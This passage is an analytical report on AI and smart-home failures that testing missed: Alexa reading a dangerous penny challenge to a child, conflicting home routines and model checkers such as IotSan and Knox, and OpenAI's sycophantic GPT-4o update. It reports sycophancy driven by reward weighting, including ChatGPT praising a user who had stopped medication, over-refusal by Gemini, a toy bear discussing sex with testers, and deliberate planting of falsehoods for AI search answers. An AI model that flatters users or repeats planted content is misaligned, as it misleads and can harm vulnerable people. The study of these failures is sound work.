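Advertisers have to cooperate with Amazon to avoid waking speakers. In *Audio Fingerprinting*, Amazon asks them to submit television advertisements at least 12 working days before the first broadcast, with distinguishable sound for three seconds on either side of the wake word. A company that wants to wake the speakers won't send in its recording. For advertisements that play on an Alexa device itself, Amazon says that "effectiveness cannot be guaranteed".

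Fingerprinting has its own drawbacks. Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo reported matches with commercials that were not in its database, and a false match could make a speaker fail to respond to its owner. The speaker also uploaded a record of its matches, which Amazon could in principle use to work out what people watch.

Another approach uses the location of a sound, so the system doesn't need to have encountered a broadcast before. A television stays in one place while people move about, and an Echo can estimate where a sound comes from by comparing when it reaches each microphone. VentureBeat reports that a system trained on 311 hours of volunteers' recordings improved the recognition of media audio by 8% to 37%, depending on the type of sound. That would help with a redubbed advertisement, though a person sitting still is harder to tell from a television.

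### The penny challenge

In December 2021 a 10-year-old girl who had been doing physical challenges at home asked the family's Echo for another one. Alexa suggested one it had found on the web, which was to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. This can cause a shock or a fire. TechRadar's *Alexa told a child to try a dangerous stunt* reports that the girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, shouted "No!" and later said her daughter was too smart to have tried it anyway.

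Here the wake word worked, the speaker understood the question, and a real user wanted the answer. Fingerprinting would have made no difference.

The stunt had spread on TikTok about two years earlier. On 21 January 2020, the fire marshal of Massachusetts warned the state's fire departments about it in an advisory, *Viral Teen Video Resulting in Fire Incidents*, and a fire captain in Utah posted a video telling people not to do it. That month, ourcommunitynow.com published an article about it. XDA Developers' *Amazon Alexa's web search results told a child to play with a power outlet* explains that Alexa searched the web when it had no answer of its own, reportedly using Microsoft's Bing. Alexa read out a passage that began "The challenge is simple" and gave the instructions without any hint of danger.

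A description of the stunt in a news article helps parents recognise it, but the same sentence becomes an instruction when a speaker reads it to a child who has asked for something to do. The search software presumably matched the girl's word "challenge" with the article's, although XDA Developers found other pages at the top of Bing's own results and could not tell why Alexa had picked this article.

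Amazon said that "as soon as we became aware of this error, we quickly fixed it", according to CNN's *Amazon's Alexa tells 10-year-old child to touch penny to exposed plug socket* (2021). Anyone who then asked for a challenge got a generic error message. This removed the dangerous answer, but it was unclear whether Alexa would still quote other sentences out of context.

In October 2024, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found Alexa telling people that a research facility in Alaska had generated the Northern Lights, and naming Full Fact as the source. Full Fact had published the claim to refute it. Its articles open with a box stating the claim and another giving the verdict, and Alexa had apparently read out only the first. Full Fact labels the two boxes in a standard format so that software can tell them apart.

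Amazon said it was working on the problem, and the wrong answers soon disappeared. The following week, Full Fact tried different questions and got five wrong answers attributed to two other fact-checking organisations (*Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers*, 2024). Amazon said its systems had pulled these responses "out of context" and that it had fixed them too. That same month, Alexa gave a death toll for Hurricane Milton before the storm had reached land. According to Lead Stories' *Hurricane Control Conspiracy Is NOT Proven By Alexa 'Predicting' Milton Fatality Number* (2024), the answer changed to "Sorry, I don't have an answer for that" within minutes of Amazon's reply. Such repairs are fast, but someone has to report each error first.

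### Tests that go out of date

A tester who asked Alexa for a challenge in 2019 could not have found an article published in 2020. Existing pages also change, as the Whopper article did in one afternoon. Pages that don't change can become outdated. In 2024 Alexa told Full Fact that Apple had removed the messaging app Telegram from its store, apparently based on an article that had been correct in 2018.

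Suppose that 2% of a speaker's web answers change each week. After a year, the share of tested answers that have never changed is

0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35.

If the maker had tested 10,000 questions before release, only about 3,500 of the results would then still match the current answers, and nobody would know which ones. The 2% figure is illustrative, and answers about the news probably change much faster than answers about lakes.

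The penny challenge was still easier to foresee than this suggests. Children often ask for things to do, and the article had been on the web for nearly two years. If Amazon had tested a list of children's requests every week and had someone read the answers, it would have had a good chance of finding this one. Even without predicting this challenge, Amazon could have decided before release that a speaker in a family home should not read out instructions from an unchecked website.

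### Assistants built on language models

Newer assistants use language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant* describes how Alexa+, the successor to Alexa, uses Anthropic's Claude and other models to hold conversations, make purchases and book reservations. The older Alexa often read a passage aloud from a single page. An assistant built on a language model can write a new answer from several pages. It may therefore keep a warning that the older system would have dropped, but it may also combine the pages into a claim that appears in none of them.

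In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search answers stated that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance, who had supposedly died of it too. Both men were alive. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died of Rabies* (Dellinger, 2026) traces the error partly to software that drew false connections between sources. The rest was the deliberate work of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members write falsehoods for AI models to pick up, and where Vance's death from rabies was a running joke. Nine years after people added cyanide to the Whopper article, planting a falsehood no longer required editing a famous page. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes writing an article on a little-visited personal website that ranked technology reporters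 by how well they ate hot dogs. ChatGPT's answers later described Germain as a champion.

Chatbots can also still fail to warn users. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a study in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The chatbots recommended the risky site in 57% of these answers, listed it without comment in 34% and warned the shopper against it in 9%.

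It is also harder to confirm that a language model's error has been fixed. After Amazon removed the penny challenge, a reporter could ask the same question again and confirm that the answer was gone. But a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar?*, Alexa+ told the reviewer that Lake Neufeld in Austria, which is 24 metres deep, was only a few metres deep. When the reviewer typed the question into the Alexa app to get a screenshot of the mistake, the answer was right every time. Even if the maker repeated a question 30 times after a repair and got 30 correct answers, the error rate could still be about one in ten by the rule of three.

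## Smart-home routines that are safe alone and unsafe together

A speaker's wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it, but a speaker that also controls the lights, locks and heating can act by itself, and other devices may then respond to what it has done.

Most connected homes have a hub, such as Amazon's Alexa, Google Home or Samsung's SmartThings, which receives sensor readings and sends commands to other devices. People program it with routines, which are stored lists of commands. A routine can start at a set time or in response to a sensor reading, a spoken phrase or another routine.

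Routines can conflict even when each is correct. The simplest conflict is over a single device. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (Huang, Chaki and colleagues, 2023) describes a heating program that closes the window because the air conditioner is on, while a ventilation program opens it to let in fresh air. Routines that control different devices can also conflict when the physical effects of one trigger another. *Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) describes two SmartThings apps. One opens a water valve to feed the fire sprinklers when it detects smoke and heat. The other shuts off the main water supply when a sensor detects a leak. In a fire, the sprinklers set off the leak sensor, and the second app shuts off their water.

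A careful householder might well install two smart-home apps that are safe alone but unsafe together. Celik and colleagues checked 65 apps and found nine that broke a safety rule on their own. Combinations of apps produced eleven more violations that did not occur when the apps ran alone.

### A camera in the dark

Menezes, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *Knox*, give a less dramatic example, in which a household has three routines:

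- At 8 p.m., turn on the outdoor camera, lock the door and turn on the porch light.
- At 1 a.m., turn off the porch light.
- When nothing has moved for ten minutes, turn off the floodlight.

The household also has a safety rule that the porch light or the floodlight must be on whenever the camera is on at night. On a quiet night, the floodlight is already off by 1 a.m. The porch light then goes off too, and the camera films in darkness until morning.

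Each routine is sensible, and so is each pair. Suppose that early in the evening the camera is off and somebody has left the floodlight on. Without the 1 a.m. routine, the porch light would stay on all night, and without the floodlight routine, the floodlight would too. Without the evening routine, the camera would never come on. A tester who tried the routines two at a time would find nothing wrong.

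Google's instructions, quoted by Menezes and colleagues, describe routines as "for convenience only, not safety- or security-critical use cases". People still use routines for cameras, locks and heaters. One SmartThings user reported that a failed automation had heated a room to 40°C.

### Too many cases to try

Testing every combination of device settings isn't practical. Thirty devices with four settings each have 4³⁰ combinations, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 36 years.

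The order of commands matters too, because a hub can run several routines at once and mix their commands. Even one routine can cause a problem before it finishes. For example, the evening routine turns on the camera first and the porch light last, so the camera may have no light while the door locks.

Suppose R routines have k commands each. That makes Rk commands, which could in principle arrive in (Rk)! orders. But each routine keeps its own commands in sequence, which allows only one of the k! ways of arranging them. Dividing by k! for each routine gives

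(Rk)! / (k!)ᴿ

possible orders. For three routines of three commands, that is 9!/(3!)³ = 362,880/216 = 1,680. For seven routines of seven commands it is about 7 × 10³⁶.

These figures are for one home whose routines are already known, but a maker doesn't know which routines its customers will have. A platform with 150 apps offers 591,600,030 different sets of five, even before counting differences in settings. Different members of a family may also install apps months apart. Customers therefore create part of what Perrow calls interactive complexity, so a useful check has to start from what a particular household has installed.

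### Model checking

Model checking can find unsafe combinations of routines without touching the devices. Engineers write a simplified description of the system that includes the states each device can be in and the events that change them. They also list the states that must never occur. A program then searches for a sequence of events that leads to one of these forbidden states. If it finds one, it prints the sequence so the engineers can see how the system reached that state.

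*IotSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to SmartThings. In one example, an app switched the home to "away" mode when its owner left. A second app was described as unlocking the door only when the user asked, but it also did so whenever the mode changed, so the door unlocked as the owner went out. The longest chain found needed four apps. When the lights went off at bedtime, one app changed the home's mode, and that change unlocked the front door while the family slept.

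The team set up 150 apps in 76 configurations, checked them against 45 common-sense safety rules and found 147 violations. They attribute 135 of these to interactions between apps and 12 to failed devices or lost messages. But a single app could cause at least one of the 135, in which an energy saver turned off the heater on a cold night.

The researchers chose six of the configurations themselves, and seven student volunteers chose the other 70. The volunteers' configurations accounted for 97 of the violations, an average of more than one each. That average isn't a rate for ordinary homes, because the volunteers worked with groups of about five apps that the researchers had picked for their ability to affect one another.

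One app offered to control "a space heater or window air conditioner". Five of the seven volunteers thought it would control both, and gave it the power sockets for both. When the room got too warm, the app would have turned on the heater and the air conditioner together. Testing the code alone would not have revealed this, because the mistake was in how people read the word "or". But it would have been easy to find before release. If five in seven is close to the true rate, a developer who watched three people set up the app would have had about a 98% chance of seeing at least one of them make the mistake.

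The violations caused by failures were harder to notice. In one, a motion sensor stopped working, so the app that should have locked the door when everyone left never ran. None of the apps that Nguyen and colleagues analysed checked whether a device had carried out a command. Security researchers have also shown that attackers can trigger unsafe interactions.

Model checking is also limited by the rapid growth in combinations described in the previous section, which engineers call state-space explosion. With five apps and ten devices, IotSan took under seven minutes on a laptop to search all sequences of eight events. Nine events took 50 minutes, ten took almost six hours, and eleven took more than 23 hours.

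To reach those times, the program already greatly simplifies the problem by following each outside event to the end of its consequences before considering the next. Without this simplification, it took 139 minutes to check three events in a home with just two apps and seven devices. With four events, the researchers gave up after a week.

IotSan also leaves out apps that can't affect one another. It saves memory with a shortcut that can skip some states, so a clean result is good evidence of safety but not proof. The program could handle about 30 apps, which the researchers thought was more than most homes had in 2018.

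### How Knox avoids the search

Knox checks routines when a household adds them, before they run. People write the safety rules separately, in a small language with words such as "if", "or" and "at most". A hub could also come with some rules built in. The maker still can't test every home itself, but it could supply each home with a checker for its routines.

Menezes and colleagues prove that checking exactly whether routines are safe is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Their proof needs only one routine and one rule. It starts with a logical formula about the devices in a home, and the problem is to find out whether any combination of settings makes the formula true. The rule requires the lamp to be on and the formula to be false, and the routine turns on the lamp. The routine is safe from every starting state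 only if no settings make the formula true. A fast, exact safety checker would therefore solve every problem of this kind quickly. The difficulty can come entirely from the rule, so having few routines doesn't remove it.

Knox gives up exactness to save time. It ignores the order in which commands arrived and records only how far each routine has got. A routine with three commands can be at four points, from none completed to all three, so three such routines have 4³ = 64 joint positions. Longer routines save much more:

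| Routines × commands in each | Possible orders | Positions to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 × 3 | 1,680 | 64 |
| 5 × 5 | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 7,776 |
| 7 × 7 | 7.4 × 10³⁶ | 2,097,152 |

At each position, Knox determines the state of every device the rule mentions. If every routine that has set a device gave it the same setting, Knox uses that setting. If the routines gave it different settings, or no routine has set it, Knox assumes whichever setting is worse for the rule.

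After all three routines in the camera example have finished, the camera is on and the floodlight is off. One routine turned the porch light on and another turned it off. Knox hasn't recorded which came last, so it treats the light as off. The rule therefore fails, and Knox can report the commands responsible.

Within its model, it misses no violations, because it assumes a state at least as bad for the rule as any the home can really be in.

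The drawback of Knox is false alarms. Menezes and colleagues counted these by comparing Knox with a program that tried every case, using randomly generated rules. With two routines of two commands, about 1% of the unsafe positions that Knox reported could not occur. With three routines of three commands, the share was just under 4%. It more than tripled with this small increase in size, though the team calls the loss of accuracy insignificant. Trying every case is too slow to measure the share in a much bigger home.

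The definition of a correct alarm is also generous, since a report counts as correct if some starting state and some order of commands would break the rule. By that definition the 1 a.m. routine is unsafe by itself, because the camera might already be on and the floodlight off. Knox also checks routines as if any of them could start at any moment, because people can start them by voice or from an app, so it may warn about a clash between a breakfast routine and a bedtime routine that the family never runs together. A household that got many of these warnings would probably stop reading them.

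Knox is fast enough to use. In a simulated home with 20 devices, it was up to 3,102 times faster than trying every case. With 500 routines, it took about a quarter of a second, while an earlier checker, TapChecker, took 69 seconds.

TapChecker compares routines in pairs, so it can miss conflicts like the one over the camera. To make the comparison fairer, the team extended it to check groups of three and tested it on 17 routines and 12 rules that only a particular pair or trio could break. The extended version still missed up to 12.2% of the conflicts, perhaps because it considers only the final state each routine produces, not the states in between. Checking larger groups could still miss conflicts. If a camera can rely on any of four lights, it may take five routines to leave it in the dark: one to turn on the camera and one to turn off each light.

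The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. One is that the hub and devices never fail, which rules out the broken motion sensor in the IotSan study. Another is that routines contain no conditions such as "only if someone is home", although Google Home has had conditions since September 2025, according to its release notes (Google, 2026). If a condition only decides whether a routine runs, a checker could ignore it and assume the routine might run whenever it is triggered. The checker would miss no problems but would raise more false alarms.

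Knox also treats commands as the only thing that can change a device's state. Given a rule that the sprinkler valve must stay open during a fire, it would still flag the leak detector's routine, even with no information about wet floors, because it allows for the routine starting at any time. But it would miss the robot vacuum cleaner that led a thermostat to heat an empty flat, because the thermostat changed its own schedule without a command from any routine, and nobody had written a rule about it.

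### When a language model runs the home

All these methods start from a known list of commands. Amazon and Google are now replacing their older assistants with Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, which use language models to interpret requests and choose which devices to control.

With Alexa+, people no longer have to remember exact phrases. Consumer Reports found that telling it "it's really damp in the bathroom" turned on the extractor fan. But The Verge found Alexa+ more powerful and less reliable than the old rule-based Alexa, and considered the underlying models a poor fit for home control because their answers vary. According to 9to5Mac, a New York Times reviewer also enjoyed better conversations but had trouble with basic commands. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), a German reviewer who had used Alexa for years complained that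 Amazon had spoiled the part that worked, and switched the new version off after a week.

Google's release notes list many similar faults, usually as it fixes them. Until March 2026, "turn off the kitchen" could turn off other devices as well as the lights, which would be a problem if one of them were a freezer on a smart plug. For people with more than one home, "turn off all lights" could also affect lights in a home they weren't in. In April, Google made changes to stop other commands from interfering with routines. In May, it fixed mix-ups between a.m. and p.m. in alarms and reduced the number of times Gemini wrongly said that it couldn't control the lights. Android Authority's *You might need to argue with Gemini to get it to work* (2026) describes a user whose speaker at first refused to play white noise, then played it after the user encouraged it.

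In May, Google changed the meaning of "stop" so that people could silence Gemini's answer without also stopping their music. By October, Google was fixing a fault in which "stop" ended the conversation but left an alarm, a timer or the music running, as Oberoi (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop*. The two problems may be unrelated. But an assistant that has to infer which of several things a person wants to stop will sometimes be wrong, and correcting one error can easily cause another.

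Google's notes and the press reports show what kinds of fault occurred, but not how often. Google says that it writes the notes with Gemini's help and that they may need correcting. Still, the faults show why a checker like Knox would work poorly here. If an assistant might turn off any device in response to a loosely worded request, a checker based on worst-case assumptions would report almost every rule as broken, which would be accurate but not useful.

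A checker could instead test each command against the rules just before the hub sends it. The rule about the camera applies whether the command to turn off the porch light comes from a routine or a language model. Menezes and colleagues leave such live checks to later work, but their account of an earlier system, APEX, shows one danger. APEX tries to satisfy a command's conditions before carrying it out. Asked to turn on the air conditioner, it first closes the windows, even if someone is cleaning the kitchen with bleach and another rule requires the windows to be open. Refusing the command or asking the user would be safer than trying to satisfy its conditions automatically.

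Language models also affect what starts a routine. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says that Alexa+ can start a morning routine when it recognises a particular person. Since May 2026, Google has let people describe a trigger in ordinary words, such as "Raccoon near trash bin", and have a camera look for it. If the camera mistakes a cat for a raccoon, a routine may start at the wrong time. Knox's pessimistic assumption that any routine can start at any time is useful here.

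Testing also takes much longer. Suppose a household uses 20 spoken commands. With a rule-based assistant, a tester could try each command once from a given starting state. With a language model, by the rule of three, the tester would need to repeat each command 300 times without a failure to show that it fails less than 1% of the time, or 6,000 trials in all. One update to the model could make those results out of date, even if the household had changed nothing.

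Such updates are frequent. Google moved Gemini for Home to a new model, Gemini 3.1, in May 2026. In September, some routines linked to alarms were failing to run, and some lights with non-English names had stopped responding to voice commands (Keverenge, 2026, *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs*). By late November, Google had fixed a fault that kept Gemini from tracking which lights it had just turned off, and some users were starting to like Gemini more (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and more*).

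A household that doesn't like the result can't go back to Google Assistant, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, which adds that the switch applies to everyone in the home and to compatible devices added later. TechRadar's *Think twice about upgrading to Gemini for Home* reports that in the early-access version, Google Assistant apparently still handled some basic tasks when Gemini couldn't determine what to do. Google plans to retire Google Assistant from home devices in August 2027.

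An update to a language model may itself combine several training changes that each looked harmless when developers tested them separately.

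## The ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI combined several such changes in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they rewrote its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

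The update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it sought users' approval at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests. Flattery was the most obvious form, but OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects examples that users reported. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." People tend to share the most outrageous replies, so although these examples show how bad the answers could get, they don't show how common such answers were.

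By then many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says it had seen much less of a year earlier. The developer Simon Willison told Fortune (2025) that they might make "meaningful life decisions" based on advice meant only to make them feel good. The harm would be a downstream consequence, since a user who carried out a plan after an approving response from ChatGPT might lose money or a marriage weeks later, when nobody at OpenAI was watching.

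### How training came to favour flattery

OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and teaches it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, OpenAI scores each answer using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

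The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Other changes involved memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Someone tells ChatGPT about a plan to put their savings into a café that serves soggy cereal. A candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on expected user approval. A flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

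candid: 8(1 − w) + 4w = 8 − 4w

flattering: 5(1 − w) + 9w = 5 + 4w

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one when w is above 0.375. Suppose w starts at 0.1 and each of three changes has the same effect as raising it by 0.1. After any two changes, w is 0.3 and the candid answer still leads by 6.8 to 6.2. After all three, w is 0.4 and the flattering answer leads by 6.6 to 6.4. A tester who tried the changes singly or in pairs would have found nothing wrong, as with the outdoor camera and its three routines.

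Even a narrow lead can matter a great deal. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training ideally multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

e^(d/β),

where d is the first answer's lead in reward and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Let β be 0.1, and suppose the model initially flattered 10% of people with plans like this one. With two changes, that share falls to about 0.03%. With the third, it jumps to 45%.

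Other research suggests that training on human ratings will usually make models more sycophantic. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) points out that when people choose the better of two answers, they tend to see agreement with their own views as a sign of quality. It cites experiments by Sharma and colleagues in which people often preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones, and argues that collecting more ratings can't solve the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a training constraint that stops agreement from increasing while keeping the model as close as possible to what it would otherwise have become. This is compatible with the first paper's argument because it doesn't rely on collecting more ratings.

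OpenAI employees gave a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. The teams that analyzed the update concluded that it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. If this weighting caused most of the harm, OpenAI could have found the problem by testing that change alone, provided the test measured sycophancy.

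### What the checks reported

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, partly because the versions tested had been selected for high scores. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had built many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety.

OpenAI then gave these candidates to some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily. These tests may have favored the fault as well as missed it. If people like flattery, a company that tries several versions and picks the most popular will tend to pick a flattering one, even if nothing in training encouraged flattery.

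The only unfavourable result came from the staff's "vibe check", and accounts differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing and some testers worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. That discussion may never have reached the formal review, but if the people who approved the launch knew about it, "slightly off" understates what they had heard.

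None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, prohibited it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but their work was not part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public collections of test questions.

A basic test would have needed few conversations. The failures in earlier sections were hard to catch because they were rare or needed an unusual combination of events, but this one was common enough for users to notice within a day or two. If HH flattered people in just 10% of suitable conversations, a sample of 30 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one example. Running a few hundred on both the old and new versions would have given a fair idea of whether the problem was growing.

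Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, agrees that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what the test would have shown. One difficulty is choosing which version to compare an update with. The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. If each update is a little more flattering than the last, a comparison with the previous version may never look alarming, so a launch test also needs a fixed limit on sycophancy.

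### Why approval does not reveal slow harm

A user clicks thumbs up within seconds of reading an answer, long before finding out whether the advice was good. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Users can approve of a model more as it does more harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In its experiments, one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility or make up after a quarrel, and more convinced that they were right. They still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models, so a thumbs-up rating would have recorded their preference but none of these effects.

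How often people return to ChatGPT is just as ambiguous. Someone who talks to it for hours every day because they are becoming delusional counts as a success by this measure. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more.

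Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. For some users the effects lasted weeks or months. HH was the default for only a few days, so it alone can't have caused most of this harm, and the cases don't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. But they suggest that a test might have to run for weeks to record the harm as well as the higher ratings.

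Even in a longer test, someone would have to look for signs of psychological distress. In 2025 OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That would be 560,000 people out of 800 million, but only about seven in an A/B test of 10,000. Until then, the company's investigators had searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. In March 2025, a month before HH was released, Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

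### A failure of testing or of judgement

The update had scored well in tests, but some staff were uneasy about it. OpenAI says it launched because of the positive signals from users and that this was "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a company that had come to treat the rate at which people returned as an important measure, and that gave such figures more weight than its staff's concerns. Willison, commenting on OpenAI's longer account, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher who studied vulnerable people's use of companion chatbots in 2020, says that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

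Georgetown Law also cites a Financial Times report from earlier in April that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. This is consistent with the company being in a hurry, but it doesn't show that anyone rushed this update.

OpenAI's defence is that its evaluations "won't catch everything", and that for subtle matters such as tone, real use reveals what testing has missed. This defence has some merit, because testers' impressions are unreliable and a company that stopped every update that somebody disliked would release very few. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about eight of those ten and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only eight of the 26 updates that made them uneasy, or 31%, would be faulty.

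But a 31% chance of a serious fault is still a good reason to wait. OpenAI could have put off the decision for a week, asked the testers what bothered them, and written some test conversations about it. It could also have spread the rollout over more than two days, starting with a small share of users. Even 1% of 500 million users is five million people, enough to produce complaints about absurd flattery. The defence is therefore stronger for the slow harms, which a careful launch might well have missed, than for flattery that users recognised almost immediately.

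### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour or personality could block its launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised an opt-in "alpha" phase, tests for sycophancy, and notices about even subtle updates. At the end of July, Georgetown Law could not tell whether OpenAI had done any of this, because the company had published no technical details and arranged no independent check.

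The clearest evidence comes from the sycophancy tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy using conversations that resemble real use, and used such scores as a reward signal in training, so flattery now counted against an answer. On the offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The agreement between the offline and live tests is encouraging because in April they had agreed only because neither measured sycophancy.

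A model trained against a measure of flattery may learn to flatter in ways the measure misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, accepts that subtler sycophancy is a large improvement in the short term, but warns that it becomes more dangerous when people don't notice it. Outsiders can't easily use a score that OpenAI designed and calculated to tell whether a model flatters less or just more subtly.

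OpenAI soon used its new sycophancy test, which it had lacked in April, on a smaller release. Some users found GPT-5 cold, so the company made it "warmer and friendlier" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the notice announcing the change and objects that "Great question!" had already begun to appear in answers.

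In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 again with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of what the company wanted. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had chosen the categories itself and warned that later figures might not be comparable. Georgetown Law asked companies to publish sycophancy results before each rollout and to record who authorised the release.

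OpenAI has not kept up regular public reporting on sycophancy. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, has no section on it. The company may still run the test internally, but in October 2026 PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article about the end of ChatGPT as a yes-man, was still relying on figures from August 2025. Sycophancy may be getting worse across the industry. A Stanford study described in Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* found that almost half of the known weaknesses of language models disappear, on average 16 months after researchers first describe them. Three weaknesses had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user.

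There is little public evidence on how often OpenAI has used the alpha phase. System cards cannot show whether behaviour has ever blocked a launch, because they describe only models that the company released. In June 2026, OpenAI announced another check, which simulates a release in advance (OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026)).

The August 2026 launch of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting test results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the model's replies followed OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the previous default model, so violations roughly tripled. OpenAI had deliberately made these conversations difficult, and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It found no increase in undesirable responses in its online tests, and launched the model.

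Once again a good result from live users had outweighed a warning, but this time the company had checked for the relevant harm among those users instead of counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also published the disagreement between the warning and the live result, and promised to investigate. OpenAI had made the same promise about such disagreements three months earlier in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). Whether the decision was sound depends on how many conversations about self-harm the online test included. These are a small share of all conversations, so even a threefold increase in bad replies could be hard to detect.

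The commercial pressure has also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

Independent experts found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist whose Stanford laboratory compared the two, praised GPT-5's advice to people in distress but said it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" as a conversation went on. Its newer tests for this problem simulate conversations in which each exchange builds on the model's own replies, and they check every reply, not only the last.

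## Talking toys whose safeguards weaken in long conversations

Safeguards that weaken over a long conversation are especially worrying in talking toys, because companies sell some of these toys for children as young as three. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy. When researchers mentioned sex or drugs early in a conversation, the bear usually gave a little information and then tried to change the subject. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sex in explicit detail and raised new sexual topics itself.

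### How a toy holds a conversation

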